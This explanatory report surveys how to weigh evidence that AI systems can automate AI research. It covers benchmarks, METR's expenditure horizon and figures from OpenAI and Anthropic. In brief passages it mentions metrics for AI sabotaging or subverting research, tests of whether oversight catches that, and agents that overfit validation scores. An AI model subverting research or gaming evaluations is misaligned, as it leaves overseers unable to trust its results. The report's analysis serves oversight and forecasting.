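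A fair comparison of two models uses the same harness for both. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement over Sol, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, since none of them gets special treatment. A forecaster who wants to know what a system can already do should pay more attention to the Provider Adapter score, because a company automating its research would use the best harness it had.

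Neither score measures research ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while a researcher often has to decide what the goal should be and may wait weeks to learn whether an idea worked. ARC Prize also chose its roughly 500 human testers from the general public without regard to puzzle-solving experience. It acknowledges that the benchmark does not capture how open-ended the real world is, and says it is still exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

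The 37-point gap cannot be assumed to hold for research either. Memory might matter more in a project that lasts months, or it might matter less because a research agent can keep its notes in files. The example shows that a poor harness can hide a great deal of ability, but forecasters cannot use it to correct the results of other tests.

### Old models in academic papers

Many published failures come from models that were already out of date when researchers tested them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

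The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available model, or roughly ten months of progress at the period's rate of about 12.5 points a year. However, fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a testing date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months. Researchers do tend to test older models, but the size of the lag is much less certain than the single figure of 10.45 points suggests.

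Readers can easily miss the problem because about 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of about the models the researchers tested. Only 21% of full papers on models with a reasoning mode report whether the mode was on.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how such shortcomings might combine. They start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and apply nine downgrades, such as an older model or fewer tools, which lower the score to 9.9%. The illustration is rough because they had direct measurements for only three of the downgrades, and even those measurements also involved changing the model. They also multiply the effects together, which assumes that the effects are independent.

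In the audit, papers with negative conclusions did not use models that were significantly further behind than those in papers with positive ones, so it does not support the claim that academics underestimate AI because they test old models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments with newer models, so nobody knows how many results would change. Their sample also covers applied uses of AI rather than AI research itself. Still, a forecaster who reads that "AI cannot design experiments" should find out which model failed, when, and with what tools before counting it as a failure of current systems.

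### Models that outsiders cannot test

Companies normally use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could win a gold medal at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) noted that the public would not get that model for months.

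The gap in ability can be large. According to Anthropic's figures in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, while Anthropic's previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 42.3%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, the scores were 77.8% and 53.4%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2% on the olympiad problems, so the model Anthropic was withholding led by only 2.4 points in mathematics. Its lead was about 20 points on the software test, where GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. A forecaster judging what companies may be hiding should therefore compare a withheld model with the best one from any company.

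In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) says Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the companies' discussions. This is evidence that the unreleased models are ahead, but the Exame article gives no test results for AI research, so a forecaster cannot use it to determine how far ahead they are or whether any of them has completed a long project.

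Undisclosed AI capabilities sometimes become public through work that others can check. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped find it. A claim that AI ran a research project by itself is much harder to check, because outsiders also need to know how much people helped.

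If companies release models within a few months, secrecy can explain the lack of a public demonstration for only a few months. That may change, because staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the laboratory, though neither company has announced such a policy. If they did, the public could go years without seeing an ability that the companies used every day. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders have little oversight of models that automate AI research inside companies, and that companies have little guidance on what to disclose.

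### Who has to prove what

A sceptic can fairly reply that we shouldn't assume an ability exists before anyone has shown it. Otherwise, a believer could explain away any failure by blaming the harness or supposing that a secret model would succeed. Poor tests and private models weaken the case against an ability, but they are not evidence for it. A forecaster who thinks a capability is close needs positive evidence, such as rapid improvement on related tasks.

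But the objection does not justify acting as if the ability were absent. Similarly, when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, drug regulators do not treat the risk as zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use an upper limit of 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, as a simple approximation to the exact bound. If none of 300 patients has the side effect, the upper limit is 1%. This limit can overstate the frequency of a rare side effect, especially after a small trial.

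How much proof to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that delaying a model's release costs a company $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm if the model had a dangerous ability. On average, the delay is worth its cost if the probability that the model has the ability is above 1%. Suppose the same company is also considering replacing its researchers with the model. It would save $50 million if the model could do their work and lose $200 million if it couldn't, so it should go ahead only if the probability of success is above 80%. If both probabilities were 30%, the company should delay the release and keep its researchers.

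A company therefore has to prove different things for different purposes. It should have to demonstrate an automated researcher if it tells investors that it has one, and to show that its model failed when tested under good conditions if it tells a regulator that the model is safely below a threshold. The company bears the burden of proof in both cases, partly because it has the evidence and benefits if people believe the claim.

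How much evidence a government needs depends on the policy. A reporting requirement imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, so even a modest probability of such capabilities can justify it. A ban on automated AI research would need much stronger evidence. Participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed on other points but broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparation should start now.

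In practice, a company can be asked to show only so many failures. To bring the upper bound below 10%, it would need 29 failures on three-month projects, and it would probably have a new model before it finished. For the 1% threshold in the release example, it would need 299 failures.

Shorter tests can avoid this problem. If a project cannot succeed without a particular step, the chance of completing the project is no higher than the chance of completing that step, including any retries. A company could run 299 one-hour tests of the step far more easily than 299 three-month projects. But it would have to show that the system could not find a way to do the research without that step.

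## Using public benchmarks of AI research tasks

Public benchmarks are the main source of shorter tests, and most that cover AI research follow the same format. The testers give an agent some starting code, computing power, a deadline and a number to improve, such as a model's error rate. The agent works alone until the deadline and hands in a program or a trained model. The testers then run it, usually on data the agent has not seen, and score the result by comparing it with the results of the starting code and a human-built solution.

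A high score supports only the claim that a specific model, with a specific harness and budget, improved a specific metric by the measured amount. It provides little evidence that the agent could choose a problem or decide what counts as progress, because people had already done both.

### The early benchmarks

OpenAI built MLE-bench in 2024 from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. The benchmark compares AI systems with the human entrants on each competition's public leaderboard. In *MLE-bench*, the best system earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each competition instead of one, its medal rate rose to 34.1%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* reports that better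 ways of searching through candidate solutions raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on MLE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, consists of handmade research engineering problems that human experts also attempted. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) has agents replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Agents did better than people on both benchmarks under short time limits and worse under long ones.

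Researchers still use PaperBench and MLE-bench Lite. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* used both in April 2026 and put the cost of one full PaperBench evaluation at about $832, which limits how often researchers can repeat it. But newer benchmarks give agents tasks closer to the work done at an AI company.

### What the Vals RSI Index measures

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), named after recursive self-improvement, has four tasks. In the compression task, an agent compresses 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text as much as it can without losing any of it. In language-model training, it improves a program that trains a small model, and the testers retrain the model from scratch three times, for 30 minutes each. In harness engineering, it builds prompts and tools around a fixed Google model so that the model grades web apps the way people do. In post-training, it tries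 to make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B better at answering financial research questions.

Vals AI measures the first two tasks in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. An H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| Task | Budget | Scores 0 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 24 hours, one H100 | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.2435 (a published compressor) | 0.6 | 1.2505, score 0.50 |
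| Language-model training | 24 hours, one H100 | 1.3699 bits per byte | 0.85 (a model published in 2019) | 0.6 | 0.8232, score 0.54 |
| Harness engineering | 12 hours, no GPUs | 50% agreement | 93.6% (the best agreement between two people) | 99% | 78.70%, score 0.19 |
| Post-training | 30 hours, 16 smaller Nvidia chips, $100 of model credits | 35.38% | 59.42% (Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model) | 99% | 40.13%, score 0.28 |

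The index is the mean of the four scores. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is

(0.50 + 0.54 + 0.19 + 0.28) / 4 ≈ 0.38

That was the highest result on 15 October 2026, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0.37. The October scores do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated in November.

No point on the scale represents self-improvement, so a score of 0.38 does not mean that a model is 38% of the way there. A model that scored 1 on every task would have reached the theoretical limit on four problems that people chose for it, without showing that it could choose a research question or manage a large training run. A system that matched the reference on every task would score only 0.5, and AI might automate a great deal of research without scoring much higher, since human researchers don't work at the theoretical limit either.

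The scale is also curved. The published scores fit the formula

score = ½ × (ln(*b* / *x*) / ln(*b* / *r*))^*k*

where *x* is the agent's result, *b* is the starting baseline and *r* is the reference, with percentages converted to error rates so that lower is better. The exponent *k* makes the theoretical best score exactly 1. For post-training *k* is about 0.32, which makes the scale extremely steep near zero. GPT-6 Astra raised the model's result from 35.38% to 35.46% and scored 0.08. This gain is less than a third of what one more fully correct answer, in one of the three test runs, would have added. Claude Opus 5.5 gained over 100 times as much and scored 0.35.

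The choice of reference matters at least as much. Vals AI mentions that Chinchilla, a far larger language model, reached about 0.66 bits per byte on similar text under a different test procedure. With 0.66 as the reference, Fable 5.2's training program would score 0.07 instead of 0.54, and the index would fall from 0.38 to 0.26. Chinchilla would be an unfairly hard reference for a program that trains for half an hour, but the 2019 model is a lenient one. It took 175 hours to train on an older chip, while the agents could use seven more years of published methods. Vals AI found that the strongest programs mostly combined and tuned known techniques.

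### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

Claude Opus 5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the whole index but behind it on the two pre-training tasks, compression and language-model training.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Language-model training | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Harness engineering | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Post-training | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Mean of all four | 0.33 | 0.27 |
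| Mean of the two pre-training tasks | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Opus's overall lead comes entirely from post-training, because Astra's advantage in language-model training offsets Opus's in harness engineering. A forecaster who cares about pre-training should use the two models' language-model training scores rather than the overall ranking.

In post-training, 20 of the 27 models failed to improve the Qwen model. Two matched its original score exactly, and 18 made it worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose its final version using simulated tools, which gave little evidence of whether the model could answer real financial questions, and the Qwen model's score fell from 35.38% to 3.54%. Even a positive score does not prove that an agent trained anything successfully. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected both versions it had trained and submitted the original model with better instructions, which raised the Qwen model's score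 to 39.99%.

Vals AI ran each model once per task, so small differences between models mean little. Grading adds more noise. When Vals AI tested one finished harness three times, the harness's agreement with people ranged from 70.7% to 74.6%, a spread as wide as the gap between first and ninth place on that task. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have identical results and costs on both pre-training tasks, so it isn't safe to count those results as two independent measurements.

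### The same achievement on other scales

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research codebases and four hours to improve the training algorithm in each. Matching the existing human-written algorithm scores 0.1. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is above that level. It scored higher on the Vals index, at 0.33, but that score is below the level of the references that Vals AI chose.

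In 124 of 290 attempts, agents produced something worse than the original algorithm. Chi and colleagues also sorted the 263 submissions with any changes by what the agents had changed. The 141 that only adjusted settings such as training length averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226. This breakdown is more useful than the overall mean for a forecaster who wants to know whether agents can come up with better methods.

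*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and harness on six tasks, from pre-training a language model to running 28 models on a cluster. Each score is the combination's result divided by that of human-built software on the same hardware, so 1 means parity. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, averaged 1.25 and roughly matched or beat the human-built software on every task. The other ten combinations averaged 0.60.

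Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have "the skills needed to reach the singularity", meaning the point where agents can take full charge of AI development. Their results don't support that strong a conclusion. On four of the six tasks, Opus 5.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.11, where 1 is parity with the human baseline. About four fifths of its margin over parity came from the other two tasks. It scored 1.82 on mid-training (an extra phase of training between pre-training and post-training) and 1.41 on building software to serve a large model. The human baseline was also existing software and published recipes, not the work of engineers given the same 12 hours to tune a system for the test. Beating a general-purpose recipe on a specific problem is useful engineering, but people routinely do it too.

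In Zhou and colleagues' data, the harness also affected scores enough to change which of two models looked better at AI research. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.49 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex.

### METR's expenditure horizon

None of these scores show whether an agent is better value than a human researcher. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that does, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the human on a larger one.

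METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR had noted in April that such contests are useful because their long history shows roughly how much human effort each improvement took.

The calculation starts with the human cost curve. METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who estimated that six of their records had taken them 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from its code. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, or about 16 after METR corrected for how much the model had underestimated the interviewees' hours. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.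 The cost of each 1% had stayed fairly steady since early 2025, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line, with each 1% costing $2,500.

For the agent curve, METR gave six models the code for the 78th record, which trained in 85.56 seconds, and access to 32 H100s. It spent up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of the chips, and recorded how much faster the code became as spending increased. Agents tend to find a few easy improvements and then progress more slowly, so their curve usually starts above the human line and later drops below it.

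If *A*(*x*) is the percentage gain an agent achieves with *x* dollars, the expenditure horizon is the point where

*A*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 reached this point at about $3,300, with a gain of 1.3%, and GPT-5.5 at about $2,300, with a gain of 0.9%. METR summarises the horizons of all six models as $0 to $3,000.

The two models with a horizon of zero, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress during their runs, but when METR reran their final code, it was no faster than the starting code. The apparent gains came from chance variation in the timings, as in Chen and colleagues' example of the 99 worthless changes. The other models' raw results also overstated their gains.

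The human cost is a rough estimate, and the horizon depends heavily on it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR expects the ranking of models to be more reliable than the dollar amounts, though the ranking reverses in the first row. It also warns that $2,500 probably understates the cost, since contestants borrowed ideas from outside research and did not count some of the time they spent thinking.

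METR lists other limitations. The measure covers only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better. It suits problems where progress comes steadily instead of in rare breakthroughs. The 78th record already contained improvements that AI had found, which left fewer easy ones for the agents. A company might have trained its model on this contest, which would distort the result. METR thinks its harness was inefficient, because experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' cost, but it doubts that a cheaper harness would change the horizons much.

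Some of the gains would also be of little use outside the contest. The speedrun's maintainer judged that he could accept changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the other changes because they relied on tricks specific to the contest's exact target.

An expenditure horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements faster than people do. If that stopped being true, the agent curve would stay above the human line at every budget. METR points out that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

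### Newer models on a similar contest

The agents METR tested are no longer the strongest available, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that newer models could change the results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's tests, closed 8%.

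This suggests that the horizons METR measured are too low for newer models, but one result can't be converted into the other. METR's agents also started close to the human record of the time, while Prime Intellect's started well behind it, with many known improvements still to make. The agents had no internet access, so they had to work out those improvements or recall them from training. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

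Chance plays a large part in these results too. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart, while the best runs of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so its results show what a model can do at its best rather than what a single run would probably achieve.

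### Visible scores, hidden scores and the time allowed

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) tests whether agents' improvements carry over to data they have not seen. Agents have 24 hours for each of 29 machine learning tasks and can submit any number of solutions. The agent sees a validation score after each submission. Whenever that score is its best so far, Bespoke Labs also scores the solution on a hidden test and never shows the agent the result.

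An agent keeps a new solution only when it scores higher on validation, so its best validation score never falls, even if the chosen solution does worse on the hidden test. On a task about making language models run faster on ordinary processors, Claude Fable 5.1 submitted a solution that scored higher on validation but lower on the hidden test than an earlier submission, a drop that nobody could have seen from the validation scores alone.

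Bespoke Labs measures the difference between the average validation score *V* and the average hidden score *T* as

(*V* − *T*) / max(|*V*|, |*T*|)

If an agent averages 0.60 on validation and 0.48 on the hidden tests, the gap is 20% of the validation score. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap alone does not prove that the agent overfitted to the validation data, because the hidden tests might be harder.

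Agents have the same problem when they build the tests themselves. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), agents designed tests to stand in for benchmarks that take more resources to run. The test that agreed best with the benchmarks the agents could see did not agree best with the hidden ones.

AutoResearchExam's main score is the average hidden score over the whole 24 hours:

Σ(*rᵢ* × Δ*tᵢ*) / *T*

Here *rᵢ* is the hidden score of the agent's chosen solution during a period of length Δ*tᵢ*, and *T* is now the total time. This average rewards agents for improving early, so the ranking can depend on when the test stops. Suppose agent A finds a solution worth 0.5 after two hours and never improves it, while agent B finds one worth 0.4 after four hours and one worth 0.7 after 16. A leads over 24 hours, averaging 0.46 to B's 0.43, but B leads over 48 hours, averaging 0.57 to A's 0.48.

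Bespoke Labs saw a similar change in ranking between real models. GPT-6 Astra often began with a strong solution and had the higher hidden score for about the first three hours. Fable 5.1 then moved ahead, but Astra's early lead kept its average score over the run higher until about hour 22. A 12-hour test would therefore have put Astra first, while the 24-hour test narrowly favoured Fable. Neither result shows which model would be ahead after three months, and a target capability that involves months of work depends much more on whether an agent keeps improving than on how quickly it starts.

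### Choosing a benchmark

The most important criterion is how closely the tasks resemble current work at a frontier company, which a task's label may not reflect. For example, Vals AI classes compression as pre-training, but the leading agents mostly used statistical compression methods instead of training neural networks, even though they had an H100. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would train a language model. The NanoGPT speedrun seems more relevant because researchers have widely adopted Muon, a training method invented for it, although the contest's models are much smaller than frontier models.

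A benchmark also needs a human reference, and a reader should check who or what it is. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets a good example by comparing its agents with a competitive human-developed research agent and requiring repeated gains and success on new tasks. Other benchmarks vary widely in their references and in the score given for matching them.

| Benchmark | Reference | Score for matching it | Agent's time per task |
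|---|---|---|---|
| Vals RSI Index | Published results, human graders and another company's model | 0.5 | 12–30 hours |
| AI4AI-Bench | The algorithm already in the codebase | 0.1 | 4 hours |
| Singularity-Bench | Existing software and published recipes | 1 | 4–12 hours |
| AutoResearchExam | A strong solution to each task | Usually 0.5 | 24 hours |

An agent should not be tested on problems whose solutions it learned in training. Hiding the test data does not rule this out, because the model may still recall the winning method. METR discarded some earlier runs that had started from a 2024 speedrun record, after Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". Even a small hint can replace much of the work. On 22 AutoResearchExam tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.441 in a short run and 0.592 after the full process. With a one-sentence hint drawn from earlier long runs,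 it averaged 0.547 in a short run, which is about 70% of the improvement from the full process. Shadow evaluations, which use questions from unpublished papers, largely avoid this problem.

Testers should publish the full budget, the harness, and which version of the model they used. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that testing Claude Fable 5 without its safeguards measures a model the public cannot use, and that Anthropic can change the safeguarded version at any time by adjusting the safeguards. A forecaster estimating what Anthropic's own researchers can do would prefer a test without the safeguards if those researchers work without them.

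Finally, testers should run the whole research process several times. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether an agent using GPT-5 could improve on the baseline methods from five recent papers, with three runs per paper. The agent succeeded in one run out of 15, and that run also beat the paper's own method. If the testers had kept only one run per paper, chosen at random, they would have had a one in three chance of reporting that AI had beaten a prize-worthy paper, and would otherwise have reported total failure.

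No benchmark can fully meet all these criteria. A contest's newest record may already include improvements made by AI, while models may know how people improved on an older one. Realistic tasks also take a lot of compute to repeat. Zhou and colleagues used about 4,000 chip-hours for their 11 combinations, enough for roughly one full attempt at each task, so five attempts would take about 20,000. Many runs on tasks that need less compute are better for comparing two similar models, because chance could easily reverse a small difference. A few long, realistic attempts are more useful for estimating how close AI is to being able to do a months-long project.

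## Using the figures that AI companies publish about their own research

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from records of their own research. This research involves vague instructions and false starts, while benchmarks give agents problems prepared in advance, so it is much closer to the target capability than any benchmark. But the company decides what to count, does the counting and chooses which results to publish.

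### What companies could measure

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics of AI research automation and its effects, sorted by how someone would collect them.

| Source | Metrics | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on research tests; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; trials of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for behaviour that developers did not intend; yearly savings in the computing power needed for a given performance | A good deal, at least for released models |
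| Surveys | Staff views on productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Only what companies publish, though outsiders can design the questions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI subverts research | Very little |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; division of computing power between activities; computing power's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval | Rough estimates of staff numbers and the use of computing power |

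Outsiders can most easily obtain the metrics furthest from daily research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of the others, such as incidents of subversion, to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

Scores on research tests are a leading indicator of automation. The share of research spending that goes to computing power lags, because it changes only after a company has bought chips and adjusted its hiring. It can also rise for reasons other than automation. If a company that spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff doubles its spending on computing power and automates nothing, the share rises from 80% to 89%.

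Bodkin and colleagues describe even the test scores as a lagging indicator. The two views are compatible, because a score comes after the training that gave the model its ability but before the change in working practice.

### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI's headline figure is the share of real research tasks that agents complete alone, which is not one of the 14 metrics. The tasks come from daily work, as in an operational record, and someone grades each attempt, as in a test.

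For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify tasks from January to July as successes or failures. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points that covered fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out unclear outcomes can substantially change a reported success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, clearly succeeding at 37 and clearly failing at 43, with the other 20 unclear. The reported rate is 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. If unclear outcomes are more common in open-ended work, the reported rate is also least informative about the tasks that most resemble a long research project.

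OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, as anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A typical "research task" may therefore not involve a research question.

According to OpenAI's November report, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied even more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

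A long project needs many kinds of work, so an agent's success depends most on the kinds it does worst. If an agent had to write inference code, launch a training run and monitor it, and succeeded at each step at OpenAI's average rate for that kind of task, it would complete all three without help about 7% of the time (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.79), again assuming the steps are independent. But people often help, and in the September data more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

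Some of the supporting evidence does not depend on an AI grader. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels as their use of agents grew, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which the questions had moved. One team stopped holding its help sessions. People who have stopped asking colleagues for help are probably getting useful answers elsewhere, which fits the high success rate on technical questions. This evidence does not show whether agents could choose a research direction.

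### How the success rate can rise without better agents

Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. To see how large this effect could be, suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 70% on monitoring tasks and 20% on coding tasks, and researchers delegate 100 tasks a month.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 7 successes out of 10 | 35 successes out of 50 |
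| Coding | 18 successes out of 90 | 10 successes out of 50 |
| All tasks | 25% | 45% |

The overall rate has risen by 20 percentage points, nearly as much as OpenAI's, because researchers have learned to give the agents the jobs they do well, not because the agents have become better at any of them.

The mix of tasks can also hide an improvement. Suppose researchers give agents 50 monitoring tasks and 50 coding tasks, and the agents succeed at 45% of them overall. The agents then improve to 80% on monitoring and 30% on coding, and the researchers respond by giving them 90 coding tasks and only 10 monitoring tasks. The overall success rate falls to 35%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

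OpenAI's September report gives some reason to expect this second effect, because researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The standard remedy is to hold the mix of tasks fixed. In the first example, applying March's proportions to October's success rates gives 25% for both months, which correctly shows no change. To do this for OpenAI, a forecaster would need the monthly success rate and task count for each kind of task.

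### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research and engineering its model Claude performs, rated on Epoch AI's automation scale. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work that Claude "leads" (level 4) rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least "collaborates" (level 3) on more than 90% of the work, and no measured area had reached full autonomy.

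"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English, because at level 4 a person still makes the request and approves the result. A person who leads a research project usually also has a say in what the project is.

The rise to 26% also partly reflects the cut-off at level 4. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, at least 64% was at level 3, and up to 10% was lower. If the remainder was all at level 2, the average was about 3.2. If February's split was 1% at level 4, 75% at level 3 and 24% at level 2, the average then was about 2.8. In that case, the share that Claude leads grew 26-fold while the average rose by less than half a level. That rise in the average may be very important, but describing it as 26-fold growth makes it sound like a different kind of change.

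Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work by models like itself, or mistake a confident progress update for finished work. The records could also mislead an impartial judge if it became fashionable for staff to mention Claude's contributions. Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index with third-party validation, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The most useful validation would have people rate a sample of February and August tasks without knowing which month each came from.

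Anthropic also uses Claude as a judge in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is far above OpenAI's 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the gap does not show that Claude is better, because the two companies grouped their tasks differently and used different judges.

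Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. Staff picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%. With only 129 moments, sampling error alone is roughly eight points in either direction for each figure. The 64% result does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because staff only picked moments where the human choice could be improved. The results show progress on a fixed set of difficult decisions, which is useful, but each decision is a single step in a session that a person had already started.

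### Has the pace of progress doubled?

If automation is making research faster, capabilities should eventually improve faster too. Anthropic let METR examine this from August to October 2026, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 times, possibly as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

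Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

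These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Based on her reading of the new study and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they now have. The data are consistent with either view, since METR's range extends from well below a doubling to well above it.

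METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this number. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and by simple subtraction the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

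The faster trend began around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, which makes the automation index hard to use as a forecast of speed. Either close collaboration between people and AI was enough to speed up research, or something else caused the early part of the acceleration. METR's belief that AI's contribution grew over time is compatible with both explanations. In either case, the 26% figure can't be converted directly into a rate of progress.

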